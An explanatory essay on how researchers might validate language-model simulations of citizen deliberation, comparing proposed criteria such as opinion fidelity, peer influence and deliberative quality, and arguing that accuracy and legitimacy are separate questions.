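# Validating simulated deliberation: what evidence would show that a simulation matches human deliberation

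## What a simulated deliberation is and the question left open

In democratic deliberation, a group studies a problem carefully, gives different points of view a respectful hearing and then comes to a reasoned judgment. Political theorists first proposed it as an ideal, and over roughly the past thirty years practitioners in many countries have turned it into events that ordinary citizens can attend. The most highly regarded format is the minipublic, a group of citizens, usually chosen by lot, who study and discuss an issue with the support of time, information and trained facilitators. The group normally ends by making recommendations. Minipublics include citizens' juries, citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, a format devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, members answer a survey before and after briefing and discussion. The purpose is to measure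 how opinion changes once people have learned about an issue and talked it over with others.

A simulated deliberation is a discussion in which one or more language models play participants who weigh a question and may revise their views. (A language model is a program, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that has learned from a large amount of text to continue any text plausibly.) A simulation needs no human participants, whereas in AI mediation people deliberate and a model drafts summaries or compromise statements for them.

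Cost explains most of the interest in simulated deliberation. Jan Leike (2023), in *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values*, estimated that a reasonably representative minipublic costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the process takes weeks or months. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) note in *HABERMOLT* that citizens' assemblies are also slow to convene and reach only a small part of the population at any one time. By comparison, Koursaris, Domalis and colleagues (2026), in *CHORUS*, ran an online discussion among ten simulated citizens at an estimated cost of less than two euros.

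### Ways of building one

The simplest method is a single prompt. Rountree and Gastil (2026), in *The Case for Using Generative AI to Run Deliberation Simulations*, give a two-sentence example in which the user tells the model to imagine people from diverse perspectives considering gun control and to write a transcript of their conversation. The model then invents the speakers and writes all their lines. This is quick, but the speakers have no views apart from the script, and if one changes her mind, the model has written that change into it. There is also nobody to survey beforehand.

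A second method gives each participant a separate persona agent, which is a language model instructed to answer and speak as a person with a profile written by the designer. The agents take turns adding to a shared transcript, and each one receives its own profile and the transcript so far before it speaks. A round ends when every agent has spoken. The designer may give each agent a questionnaire in private before the discussion and repeat it after several rounds, which at least makes it possible to measure changes of opinion.

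The *CHORUS* system is a version of this for web forums, where people do not take turns. Each agent has an expected number of posts per unit of time, and a Poisson process with that rate determines when it next posts. Another random draw determines whether it replies to somebody or starts a new comment. Koursaris and colleagues chose this design because they expected agents that chose when to post to follow the underlying model's habits rather than a forum user's. Their pilot, on extreme weather and climate change, ran for twenty minutes with four casual users, three advocates, two sceptics and one expert. The casual users wrote 10 to 20 words at a time and saw only the recent discussion, while the expert wrote 50 to 100 words and saw all of it.

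The designer chose these settings, so if the expert in such a forum talks at length while the casual users comment briefly, the transcript looks lifelike because it was set up that way. Thirty experts assessed the discussions for realism, coherence and usefulness for analysis. Their assessments help if the aim is to produce test data for text-analysis software, as it partly was. But they record readers' impressions of the text, and a discussion can seem realistic without resembling the one that a particular group of people would have had.

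The third method builds each agent from a real participant's records, which may be survey answers, an interview or a statement in the person's own words. For example, *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) uses first-wave survey data from the Shin-Kori deliberation, a 2017 South Korean exercise on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. The organising committee had released the data without names or contact details. If the records also cover what participants thought after deliberating, a researcher can compare each agent with the person it was built from. Invented personas have no human counterparts, so a researcher can compare them with real participants only as a group.

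Richer records do not guarantee a more individual agent. On *HABERMOLT*, a public platform, agents deliberate on behalf of absent users, who can inspect and correct what their agents wrote. This is strictly delegation, not simulation, but the agents face the same difficulty. Each agent interviews its user and keeps a written memory of the user's views. Low and colleagues measured how alike the opinions within a deliberation were, using cosine similarity, which approaches 1 as two texts get closer in meaning. Opinions written from memory alone averaged 0.745, while those written after the agent had interviewed its user on the topic averaged 0.649. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory opened with the same phrase. Agents with longer memories wrote opinions that were, if anything, slightly more alike. The size of the gap is uncertain because the interview group held only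 33 opinions, and people who sit for an interview may differ from those who do not. Still, the result is consistent with the suspicion that the model falls back on its default view of a topic where the record of the person is thin.

Finally, a researcher can leave out the discussion and have each persona answer a questionnaire, read a briefing and answer again. This is not a simulated deliberation by the definition above, because the personas don't discuss anything with each other. It reproduces the learning part of a deliberative poll and is useful mainly for comparison. If opinions change just as much after the briefing alone, there is no reason to credit the discussion for the change.

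### From simulated respondents to simulated citizens

The components of these methods come from survey research. In *Out of One, Many* (2023), Argyle and colleagues conditioned the language model GPT-3 on the backgrounds of real respondents to large American surveys and compared its answers with the human ones. They called the result a silicon sample. Its respondents don't interact, and the method estimates opinion at a single moment.

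Leike, who then worked at OpenAI on alignment (the problem of making AI systems act on human intentions and values), proposed adding the conversation. His essay appeared on 9 March 2023 on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. The essay begins with the fact that chatbots constantly get questions on which reasonable people differ because they value different things, such as how to answer someone who asks about abortion. AI companies mostly settle these questions themselves. A minipublic would have a better claim to settle them, but there are millions of such questions. *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec*, a later essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes the same point more concretely, suggesting that an AI system might consult its assembly several times in one chat.

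Leike set out four steps. First, developers collect value-laden questions, starting with those that chatbots already face. Second, they hire people of varied backgrounds to deliberate on these questions, with AI assistants to look up facts, and record everything. Each participant also writes a page or two on the experiences and convictions that shape their views. Leike preferred this to demographic data because people in the same demographic group often disagree. Third, the developers train a language model on the recordings to predict how a person with a given background takes part. Fourth, copies of the model, each given a different background, deliberate on a new question, and some rule, such as a vote, turns the result into an answer. Leike imagined a button beside each ChatGPT reply that would let a user dispute it and convene a simulated minipublic on the spot.

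Unlike all the prompted models, Leike's model would learn from people who were actually deliberating. This difference bears on validity because a prompted model has to rely on what it learned about argument and persuasion from text in general, much of which was not written in a spirit of deliberation.

Leike also considered three ways to measure whether the simulation worked. The first was the usual training score, which rewards a model for predicting the exact next word. He thought this was of little use, since the wording of a contribution matters less than its spirit. The second was to have the human deliberators rate how well the model represented them. The third was to compare the decisions of simulated minipublics with those of real ones. He regarded this as closest to what we care about, but also the most expensive, because it requires real minipublics. He wanted such checks to continue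 after the system was in use, and pointed out that they work only if the simulated backgrounds belong to actual people who could hold the same deliberation.

Two of his remarks fit poorly with the rest of the plan. He listed as an advantage that a designer could make simulated participants more willing to compromise than people usually are, though he conceded that this makes them less faithful. He listed as a drawback that it was technically hard to get simulated participants to learn about a new topic and change their minds during a discussion. He was writing about the models of early 2023, and today's are far more capable. But learning and changing one's mind are what set a deliberation apart from a survey, and greater capability does not guarantee that simulated participants will change their minds when, and as much as, real people would.

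### The case for running simulations

Rountree (University of Houston-Downtown) and Gastil (Pennsylvania State University) brought the idea to scholars of deliberation in 2026, in the *Journal of Deliberative Democracy*. Their procedure requires no training on recorded deliberations, and anyone with access to a chatbot can follow it. They tried it with OpenAI's GPT-4o and published it as a series of prompts.

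The user names a policy issue and has the model write ten one-paragraph personas with different standpoints on it. The user then asks which perspectives are missing and has the model revise the set of ten. Next, the user sets the goal, which is to produce five policy options with the pros, cons and trade-offs of each. The model divides the personas into two groups, and the user supplies background information for them to consider. Each group discusses which values are at stake, and the model merges the two lists. The model reshuffles the groups, has each brainstorm ten options, and merges the results. It then reshuffles the groups again and has both evaluate every option, linking each pro and con to one of the values. Finally, it ranks the options on behalf of each persona.

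The procedure is more elaborate than a single prompt, but one model still writes every persona in one chat. The prompts don't elicit the personas' views of the options before they talk, so a run produces final rankings but no measure of change. The last prompt also requires the rankings to match the personas' values and perspectives. This is a sensible precaution against incoherent output, but it also pulls each persona back towards its starting profile, whatever the others have argued.

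Rountree and Gastil illustrate the method with a discussion of mental health in schools. A facilitator asks which values are at stake. A parent names equity, because only some families can afford private therapy. A school counsellor raises access, since students wait weeks for an appointment, and a student wants counsellors who understand her culture. Another parent, also a teacher, worries about where the records go. A principal and a state legislator then weigh parents' right to know against students' need for confidentiality. The discussion covers the issue reasonably well, but it is remarkably orderly. Each speaker contributes a consideration, the facilitator labels some of them, and nobody gives up a position in the passage the essay reproduces. Rountree and Gastil grant that real talk is full of false starts and digressions, and that their dialogue seems artificial because it is so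 tidy. They reply that novelists, too, must depart from real speech to write dialogue that sounds real. That is a fair defence of the style, but it leaves open whether a real group of parents, teachers and students would have raised these points or moved from them to the same conclusions.

How much that matters depends on how the simulation is used. One proposed use is training facilitators. A trainee watches a simulated discussion, intervenes, sees how the participants respond, reads their answers to a simulated survey on how fair the facilitation was, and perhaps tries again with the same group. Another is consultation in an emergency. Oregon convened a citizens' assembly on recovery from Covid-19 in July and August 2020, which was fast for a minipublic but still too late to prevent the main conflicts. Rountree and Gastil imagine a health official in New Zealand who, faced with a new virus,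 gets a simulated deliberation within minutes and uses it as a starting point for gathering comments from affected communities over the next 72 hours. They also suggest using simulations in classrooms, for cheap experiments on the design of deliberations, and to add missing perspectives to human groups when the stakes are low.

In all of these uses, people can still notice errors, which fits the essay's general view that simulations should complement human judgment. The essay also suggests that local governments and other bodies short of money might run simulations instead of advisory minipublics. This use requires a more accurate simulation. A trainee loses little if the simulated group is somewhat too polite, but a town council with no assembly for comparison is relying on the simulated recommendations being close to those its residents would have made.

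Rountree and Gastil do not claim to have shown that language models playing a group of citizens would argue, change their minds and reach conclusions as a human group would. They call it an open question whether a model can simulate critical aspects of deliberation such as arriving at good judgments. They include a table of questions for validation studies but describe the empirical work as "a promising area for future research" beyond the scope of their essay. They then discuss how simulations should be used, assuming that good ones are possible.

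## What "authentic" could mean and which criteria have been proposed

In their questions for validation studies, Rountree and Gastil ask how "authentically" a model simulates what happens in a group and in each of its members. The word needs pinning down, because researchers who have tried to answer have measured quite different things. A simulated deliberation is authentic, in the sense that matters here, if it matches human deliberation in the respects that its intended use depends on. Those respects differ between, say, training a facilitator and advising a council. Someone who calls a simulation authentic could be making any of five claims:

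- *It seems real.* Readers take the transcript for a record of people talking, or believe that the named speaker could have said it.
- *It is good deliberation.* The discussion meets the ideals that theorists set for deliberation, such as balance, respect and attention to reasons.
- *The opinions match.* At a given moment, the simulated participants hold the same views, in the same proportions, as the people they stand for. Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, call this static fidelity.
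- *The changes match.* After the same briefing or discussion, simulated opinions move in the same direction as human ones and by a similar amount. Wali and Tayyab call this dynamic fidelity.
- *The causes match.* Simulated opinions change because of the things that change people's minds, such as a fact in the briefing or another participant's argument.

Jang and colleagues, in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, distinguish a normative standard from a descriptive one. A simulation meets the normative standard if it comes close to a balanced and inclusive discussion in which participants respond to reasons. It meets the descriptive standard if it resembles what people do closely enough for its results to apply to real settings. The claim that a simulation is good deliberation falls under the normative standard, and the claims about opinions, changes and causes fall under the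 descriptive one. Whether a simulation seems real falls under neither, because that concerns the reader's impression.

### Where the senses come apart

Suppose five agents running on the same model discuss a carbon tax. They justify what they say, treat each other with respect, respond to each other's points and end in agreement. They would score very well on the Discourse Quality Index, a coding scheme researchers often use to rate each contribution to a discussion for qualities such as justification, respect and concern for the common good. But the agents agreed before the discussion began, and if the public they represent is evenly divided, their opinions do not match it. Flechtner (2026) warns in *The Deliberative Deficit* against mistaking such "convergence among the already-similar" for the integration of different views.

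The five agents may not even have had a good discussion. The organisers of a minipublic select its members to ensure a range of views, so people scoring the discussion can take that range for granted. Researchers can't do the same with a simulation, because agents built on one model, or on models with overlapping training data, start out much more alike than people chosen by lot. Flechtner, drawing on the political theorist Hélène Landemore, holds that deliberation gets much of its value from bridging real differences. On that view, the agents fall short of the ideal too, even if they talk well.

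A simulation can also produce the right vote without any exchange between its participants. Suppose a human panel moves from 50% to 60% in favour of a proposal, and so does a group of agents that each saw only their own earlier turns. The agents match the panel's initial opinions, its final opinions and the change between them. Jang and colleagues call this arrangement a sealed monologue. They use it as a control condition because it lets agents keep talking but removes the peer effect, the part of an opinion change that comes from what other participants say. In their experiments, most models' final opinions were nearly the same in monologues and debates, and the monologues scored at least as high on justification, common good and respect.

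Whether simulated participants need to influence one another depends on what the user wants to know. A user who only wants a forecast of the vote may not care how the agents arrived at it. But agents that are unaffected by other participants can't usefully predict how the vote would change if the group included more tenants, or if a facilitator drew out its quieter members.

A simulation may also get the vote right from memory. In 2017 the Shin-Kori panel recommended resuming construction of the two reactors, and all six models that Jang and colleagues tested named this outcome correctly when asked directly, without a persona. A simulation of the panel could therefore reach the right majority just because the model's training text included news reports of the result. Such a match would not depend on the briefing or the discussion, and it would not show whether the simulation could predict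 the outcome on an issue that no panel has yet considered. Jang and colleagues repeated their simulation with a made-up name for the plant, which is an easy and sensible check, though a model might still recognise the case from its other details. In their study the agents missed the panel's final result under both names, so there was no correct result that memory could have produced.

In a human discussion that goes badly, two people might do most of the talking, someone might dismiss a newcomer with a stereotype, and the group might settle on the option that came up first. A simulation that reproduced all of this, including the vote and the reasons for it, would be excellent by descriptive standards but poor by normative ones. Fairer turns and better arguments would make it better deliberation but a less accurate simulation. Better models won't remove this conflict, because no single transcript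 of such a discussion can meet both standards.

Proposals for simulation tend to shift from one standard to the other. One example is Leike's idea of participants who are unusually willing to compromise. Rountree and Gastil suggest that researchers could train models on specially chosen data to bring them closer to the ideals of deliberative democracy. Such training makes sense for a classroom demonstration of good practice, but it would distort a forecast of what a particular group of residents would decide. It might not help a trainee facilitator much either, since she needs to practise on difficult participants.

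### Why seeming real is weak evidence

Most researchers who simulate social life with language models have validated their simulations by how real the results seem. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed 35 papers on such simulations. Subjective judgments of believability were the only primary method of validation in 22 of them, and the only method of any kind in 15. In the worst cases, researchers asked a language model to rate the believability of its own output. Larooij and Törnberg prefer operational validity, which requires a model to match the mechanisms of what it represents across the range of situations it is intended for.

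Believability is one of the older criteria. In the 2022 version of *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues proposed four tests for a language model that stands in for survey respondents. The "Social Science Turing Test" requires the model's answers to be indistinguishable from human ones. Backward continuity requires that readers can infer the persona's background from the answers, and forward continuity requires that the answers follow naturally from that background. Pattern correspondence, the test closest to static fidelity, requires the relationships between ideas, demographics and behaviour to resemble those in human data.

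GPT-3, a model from 2020, did well on the Turing test. Argyle and colleagues showed 2,873 people lists of four words that described Democrats or Republicans. The readers attributed 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's lists to a human. A four-word list gives readers little evidence of whether a machine wrote it, and Argyle and colleagues did not treat this test as enough by itself. They set no numerical thresholds for any of their four criteria and asked instead for repeated support across different data, measures and groups.

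*LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2026) tests perceived authenticity using 520 answers that panellists gave to audience questions on BBC1's political debate programme *Question Time*. GPT-4 Turbo impersonated each panellist and answered the same question, given only the opening paragraph of the panellist's Wikipedia article. A representative sample of 948 British adults, recruited in June 2024, rated the answers on five-point scales, believing that all of them came from the programme. They rated authenticity as how likely it was that the named speaker had really said this in a debate.

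The raters in Herbold and colleagues' study found the generated answers more authentic than the real ones. On an effect-size scale from 0 (no difference) to 1, the difference in authenticity was 0.55 when raters saw a single answer, and the differences in relevance and coherence were above 0.8. The authenticity gap shrank to 0.28 when raters saw the real and generated answers side by side, and to 0.25 when they also read the speaker's biography. When the researchers attached a real answer to the wrong panellist, its authenticity score dropped, so the raters were not just approving everything and evidently had some idea of what each speaker might say.

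They could not judge whether the speaker had said it. Other participants compared the content of the paired answers and found about half of the pairs dissimilar and only about a third similar. Herbold and colleagues then examined 50 of the dissimilar pairs themselves. In 13 of these, GPT-4 Turbo had taken a different position from the real panellist, which suggests that it did so in around 13% of all pairs. In another 14, the generated answer addressed a question the panellist had dodged. How closely a generated answer matched the original in content had almost nothing to do with how authentic it seemed (the correlation was −0.16), so a generated answer can seem more authentic than the politician's own and still take a different position.

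The raters may even have scored answers higher for being unlike human speech. The panellists were talking live on national television, and they used phrases like "I think" far more often than GPT-4 Turbo did. The generated answers stayed on topic and often reused the question's wording. If readers take relevance and coherence as signs of authenticity, a designer could raise a simulation's score by making its speech less like human speech.

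The experiment is limited as evidence about deliberation because it covers single answers from well-known people, not an exchange among ordinary citizens, and used only one model, which is now old. As few as two raters judged each item in each part of the study, and they agreed only modestly. A newer model would probably write more convincing answers, which would make errors in the content harder for readers to notice.

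Flamino, Modi and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the limits of large language models in debating humans*, ran debates in which groups of six humans, six agents, or three of each tried to reach a consensus. The agents kept to the topic better than the humans and made all the players more productive. They also blended in, even though the human players found them less convincing and less confident than other people, and several measures of their behaviour differed from the human ones.

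Fluent dialogue can also make it harder to see why a simulation turned out as it did. *Too Human to Model* (Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell, 2025) illustrates this with a thought experiment about how a new product spreads. The classic Bass model describes adoption with two numbers, one for the influence of advertising and one for the influence of people who already have the product, so a modeller can see what drives adoption. The thought experiment replaces the model's simple agents with ones that talk. A cautious agent might now buy the product after hearing one cheerful anecdote, even one about a shared experience that never took place, and the modeller would have reason to suspect that the role-play had broken down. The modeller could instruct the agents to buy once enough friends have done so, but then the conversation would be superfluous.

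Likewise, if a simulated citizen says that a neighbour's argument changed her mind, that statement is more text from the model. It does not show that she would have kept her old view if the neighbour had stayed silent. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, a 2025 review of language models in social simulation, makes a similar point about mistaking plausible behaviour for a faithful mechanism. A simulation that rests on this mistake may fail when someone uses it to predict what would happen under different conditions.

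### Four sets of criteria

Because impressions are unreliable, the useful criteria depend on comparison or experiment. Rountree and Gastil list four issues for validation. For *participant representation*, researchers would study public debate on the issue, interview a varied set of people, and look for perspectives that the simulation omitted or stereotyped. For *group dynamics*, they would compare shifts in the simulated group with those in deliberation experiments, where, for example, human participants tend to become less polarised when their group considers diverse arguments. *Individual dynamics* concerns how each person's opinion changes, which in human deliberation tends to go with learning more about the policy. *Quality of judgments* covers whether the reasoning draws on good sources and connects with the participants' values, and whether factual judgments stay the same when the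 researcher alters something irrelevant, such as an emotional appeal.

Quality of judgments is a normative criterion, while the others are mainly descriptive, and a simulation may be unable to satisfy both kinds. If an emotional appeal would have swayed the real participants, agents that ignored it would meet the criterion for quality of judgments but fail the one for individual dynamics. Rountree and Gastil don't say which should count for more.

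To compare simulations with human evidence, they recommend Turing Experiments, a method from *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2023), by Aher, Arriaga and Kalai. A researcher picks a phenomenon that social scientists have documented well, runs the corresponding study with simulated participants, and checks whether the phenomenon reappears. A Turing test instead relies on a judge's failure to tell machine from human. Well-documented findings are especially likely to appear in a model's training text, so memorisation is again a problem. A general tendency is also easy to reproduce. Any simulation whose agents drift towards the middle will show less polarisation, whatever the particular group of people would have done.

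Jang and colleagues propose two conditions that they consider necessary for any simulation of how a given population would deliberate. Opinion representation (A1) requires persona agents to reproduce how opinions are distributed across the population's demographic groups. Without it, a group with the right mix of ages and regions still misrepresents the public. Interaction (A2) requires agents to respond to each other, so that the exchange shapes what they consider and conclude. Otherwise, changes of opinion may have nothing to do with the discussion. The models they tested did poorly on A1, and much of the agents' opinion change did not depend on peers. Jang and colleagues also used the Shin-Kori survey waves to test whether agents change as a real deliberating public did.

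Wali and Tayyab focus on that further question. They survey the persona agents, give them a balanced briefing and survey them again without showing them their earlier answers. They then compare the average shift with that of people in a real deliberative poll and sort the result into four categories. If the human average falls by 0.2 points on a scale from 0 to 10, a similar fall in the simulation is a *match*, a fall of a whole point is an *overshoot*, a rise is a *reversal*, and almost no movement is *rigidity*. The categories are useful because each error would mislead a user differently. An overshoot makes a briefing look far more powerful than it is, while a reversal could lead an official to conclude that deliberation does harm. None of the five models they tested matched people on questions about the opposing party.

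Flechtner asks whether a group of agents can be said to deliberate at all, and tests three dimensions: the quality of the talk, the outcome, and diversity. He measures the outcome with the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI), a group score for how consistently agreement on considerations goes with agreement on policy preferences. Two people who weigh cost and fairness the same way but rank the policies in opposite orders lower the score, while two who differ on both do not, so a group can score well and still disagree about what to do. He measures diversity as the average distance between the members' survey answers. He considers all three necessary, because good talk with no gain in DRI is form without substance, a gain without diversity is agreement among people who were already alike, and diversity without either amounts to parallel monologues. The language models he reviews did about as well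 as people on the quality of talk but fell short on outcome and diversity.

The four sets cover different parts of the ground:

| | Rountree and Gastil | Jang and colleagues | Flechtner | Wali and Tayyab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good deliberation | Quality of judgments | Scores for the talk, but not as a condition | Quality of the talk; gain in DRI | No test |
| Opinions match | Range of perspectives | Opinions by demographic group (A1) | Spread of opinions only | No test of starting opinions |
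| Changes match | Group and individual shifts | Comparison with a real poll, in addition to A1 and A2 | Change in DRI and in spread | Match, overshoot, reversal or rigidity |
| Causes match | Link between knowledge and opinion change | Peer effect (A2) | Discussion compared with a repeated survey | Real briefing compared with an irrelevant one |

None of the four tests whether the transcript seems real to readers. All of them require evidence beyond a single transcript, and more than a survey at one point in time. Each has gaps that another partly fills.

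Wali and Tayyab measure only the shift in opinion, so personas whose initial opinions differ from people's can still count as a match. On one question, GPT-5.1's personas began 3.2 points below the human average. The people in the poll also had moderated discussions and sessions with experts, while the personas mainly had a briefing to read. A mismatch could therefore reflect what the personas missed as well as how they reason. Wali and Tayyab's control with an irrelevant briefing, however, is a good test of what causes a shift. Two of the models became less hostile to the other party after reading about topics such as pasta and chess. This would look like the moderating effect of deliberation if only the direction of the shift were considered.

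Flechtner's diversity measure has a different limitation, since two groups can be equally spread out around quite different positions. His repeated survey without discussion shows whether a session had an effect, but unlike a sealed monologue, it can't separate the effect of what agents heard from the effect of what they said themselves.

Jang and colleagues have no human figure to compare with A2. They can measure the peer effect among agents, but the Shin-Kori surveys do not distinguish between what panel members learned from one another and what they learned from the experts in the same sessions. If the members of some human group hardly listened to each other, an accurate simulation of them would fail A2. To that extent, A2 brings a normative assumption into a test meant to be descriptive. Neither A1 nor A2 covers arguments. A simulation may have the right share of opponents and still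 give them reasons that no real opponent would offer. Of the four sets, only Rountree and Gastil's includes a direct comparison of simulated perspectives with those that people express.

The proposed conditions are also necessary for different claims. Flechtner's dimensions concern whether a system can deliberate, while A1 and A2 concern whether it represents a particular public. An accurate simulation of a town where nearly everyone agrees would show less diversity of views than a typical citizens' assembly. Flechtner also notes that respectful human deliberations sometimes fail to improve participants' reasoning, and an accurate simulation of one would show no gain in DRI. Failing one of his tests would count against the claim that such a simulation deliberates, but not against the claim that it describes people accurately.

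A simulation that fails a necessary condition can be ruled out, but one that meets it may still be wrong in other ways. For example, agents could start with opinions that exactly match the population's and then always adopt the view of whoever spoke last. They would satisfy A1, and they would satisfy A2 because they respond to each other. Yet their final vote would depend on the speaking order, which is not how most people make up their minds. A check for dynamic fidelity would expose these agents in many cases, but not when the last speaker happened to take the side that the human panel chose. Flechtner likewise describes a pass on all three dimensions of his own framework as evidence of deliberative capacity but not proof.

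*Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) identifies two mistakes that lead people to overestimate what passing a validation test shows. The first is to assume that validating the individual agents validates the simulation. Personas that answer a survey correctly on their own, as A1 requires, may still behave unlike people in a group. The second is to assume that a simulation that reproduces a known outcome can predict unknown ones. Different processes can produce the same vote, but their results may differ once the briefing, membership or speaking order changes. A user who wants to explore such changes needs evidence about the process that produced the vote.

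## Why the empirical question is separate from the ethical one

When Rountree and Gastil ask whether and how people should run simulations, they simply assume that high-quality ones are possible. They can take up the ethics before the evidence is in because they treat it as a second question, which the first leaves open. The argument for treating the two separately goes like this:

1. Whether a simulated deliberation matches a human one, in the respects that a use depends on, is a matter of fact. Researchers find out by comparing the two.
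2. Whether someone ought to use the simulation depends partly on such facts, but also on values, such as who has the right to decide and what taking part is worth to people.
3. At least one use would be wrong even if the simulation were perfectly accurate.
4. At least one use would be acceptable even if the simulation were inaccurate.
5. Therefore accuracy does not show that a use is acceptable, and the acceptability of a use does not show that the simulation is accurate.

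The argument shows only that we can't infer the answer to the ethical question from the answer to the empirical one, or the reverse. One good counterexample in each direction is enough to show this. Accuracy may still matter a great deal to the ethics of a particular use.

### Accurate but illegitimate

Even if a pollster could predict an election result exactly, it would be wrong to cancel the vote and install the predicted winner, because voters have a right to make the choice themselves. Deliberation is a harder case, since minipublics usually only advise and most citizens never sit on one.

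The political philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Can Democracy be Deliberative and Participatory?* (2017) that giving even human minipublics the power to decide would make the political system as a whole less legitimate. If she is right, giving that power to a simulation that perfectly matched a minipublic would have the same problem.

Lafont's objection in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020) is based on the idea of blind deference. A person defers blindly, in Lafont's sense, when she has no reason to expect the other party's decision to match the one she would have made herself if she had thought about it with the relevant information. A voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin defers blindly, but someone who knows nothing about a technical issue and relies on an expert does not, provided she has reason to believe the expert shares her aims. A citizen who accepts majority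 decisions because she thinks majorities are usually correct has a reason to defer, but Lafont counts this as blind too, because a correct decision could still go against the citizen's interests and values.

Some theorists have suggested that citizens with no opinion on a referendum question could vote as a minipublic recommends. Lafont replies that unless the minipublic was unanimous, these citizens have no more reason to think its majority shares their values than to think its minority does. She imagines such voters raising support for a proposal from 65% to 80%, which would give a false impression of its popularity and harm the people campaigning against it. Her argument also applies to a simulation that always reproduces the minipublic's majority, because a citizen could learn from it what the minipublic would have recommended but not whether she would have agreed.

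Accuracy about individuals would matter more. If an agent could reliably predict what a particular person would conclude after reflection, that person would have the reason Lafont requires for expecting to agree with it. The agents on *HABERMOLT* come closer to this than a simulated assembly does, because they start from the views of particular users. An empirical finding can therefore bear on whether deference is blind.

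Even this kind of accuracy does not answer another of Lafont's arguments. She argues that citizens who disagree live under the same laws, so they owe each other justifications that take the other side's views seriously. They have to change each other's minds, and she holds that they can't delegate this to a few people and then follow the result. She gives the example of a majority that favours editing the genes of human embryos. The majority might think that gene editing is harmless, or that its benefits outweigh its risks, and each reason has different implications for a person's other beliefs. An agent might correctly predict that a citizen would come to agree with the majority, but the citizen would not have done the thinking that makes the view her own.

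Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, list six values of democratic procedures. Three belong to the procedures themselves: equality, authorisation (citizens control those who exercise power on their behalf, and can hold them to account) and participation, which lets people exercise civic virtue. The other three concern what the procedures achieve. Conciliation gives the losers a reason to accept the result, transformation brings opponents closer together through engagement, and collective intelligence produces better decisions. Lazar and Manuali then consider language models that represent individual voters. They think it is infeasible at present to build models that reliably predict voters' judgments, but they set this objection aside and ask what would be wrong with representatives that worked well.

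Critics still object to simulated deliberation even if they assume it is accurate. People don't develop civic virtue by leaving politics to an agent. When two opponents meet and come to see the matter from each other's side, the encounter is valuable whatever positions they end up with. Accurate representatives would also still need a rule that turns their judgments into a decision. The losers can follow a majority vote and see that they lost, but they can't inspect how a language model reached its result. A good track record might reassure them somewhat, but it wouldn't let them check the decision in front of them. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) also acknowledges that language models could be extremely useful, for example in translating between participants, but argues that a trade-off with legitimacy will always remain.

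Part of Lazar and Manuali's case does depend on accuracy. They suspect that "ersatz deliberation" among agents would produce worse decisions, in part because the agents might lack the cognitive diversity of the people they represent. Evidence that the simulation is faithful could remove that doubt. They also think equality and authorisation matter much more for the coercive power of the state than for the conversational norms of a chatbot. Someone could therefore oppose a simulated legislature on all of these grounds and still have few qualms about Leike's proposal, in which simulated minipublics decide how a chatbot answers contested questions.

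A simulation also can't give people the benefits of taking part in deliberation. Studies have found that, under the right conditions, participants learn about the issue, gain confidence in their ability to engage in politics, trust political institutions more and become more public-spirited. Rountree and Gastil acknowledge that a simulation without human participants will certainly not have these effects. Better models would not help, because even if the agents changed exactly as a human group would have, no citizen would have learned anything. How much is lost depends on what the simulation replaces. If a council cancels an assembly of a hundred residents, those residents miss the experience. If the council could never have afforded an assembly, no one loses that experience, although a council with a cheap substitute may also stop looking for the money.

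### Inaccurate but acceptable

A teacher showing a class how a citizens' assembly proceeds doesn't need a simulation that accurately forecasts human deliberation, and neither does a developer testing text-analysis software. The same is true of an official who runs a simulation before a public meeting to find arguments she has not thought of. Reading an argument that no resident would make wastes only a minute of her time, and a good argument deserves consideration whether or not a resident would make it.

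Flechtner's distinction between using a language model as a tool and using it as an epistemic agent helps to show when inaccuracy starts to matter. People using a tool keep the authority to judge what counts as a good reason and whether the group has reasoned well, whereas they treat an epistemic agent's contributions as positions that somebody has already reasoned through. The official could use the same transcript in either way. She uses it as a tool when she checks the arguments in it. If she tells the council that residents would favour a bypass after considering the matter, she is relying on the simulated citizens' reasoning in place of the residents' own, and an error could mislead the council about the people it governs.

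### Objections to the separation

Even the empirical comparison between simulated and human deliberation involves value judgments, because researchers have to choose which human group to use as the benchmark, what to measure and how much error to tolerate. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández notes that "bias" can mean either an inaccurate prediction or a socially undesirable tendency. A simulation that accurately reproduced an unequal human discussion would be biased only in the second sense.

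The choice of measure raises the same problem. Flechtner concedes that his own main measure, the DRI, captures neither power nor whether participants receive recognition. He adds that his framework belongs to one democratic tradition, and that theorists who see democracy mainly as a way of adding up preferences would worry more about distortions in the count than about the quality of the reasoning before it. Lazar and Manuali would tolerate less error from a language model that summarises public submissions than from a human official, because nobody can hold the model accountable and its biases affect far more cases.

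Values determine which question the researcher asks, but not the answer. Suppose a human panel ends with 60% in favour of a proposal and a simulation of it ends with 56%. A person who tolerates an error of five points will call the simulation accurate enough, and one who tolerates two points will not, but they agree that the gap is four points. The word "validated" combines this measurement with a judgment that the error is small enough. Researchers can keep the two separate by stating how much error they will accept, and why, before they see the results. They have less control over what happens to a measure afterwards. Flechtner warns that once a metric becomes a condition for deployment, it changes what people count as good deliberation.

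The empirical and ethical questions are harder to separate when a simulation misrepresents a group, as persona agents have often done. If simulated immigrants voice only a stereotype of what immigrants care about, the simulation is inaccurate and also seems to wrong the people it is meant to represent. Lazar and Manuali describe a similar connection in summaries of public consultations. A summary that omits a minority's warning of serious harm is a poor summary, and it also undermines the minority's equal standing.

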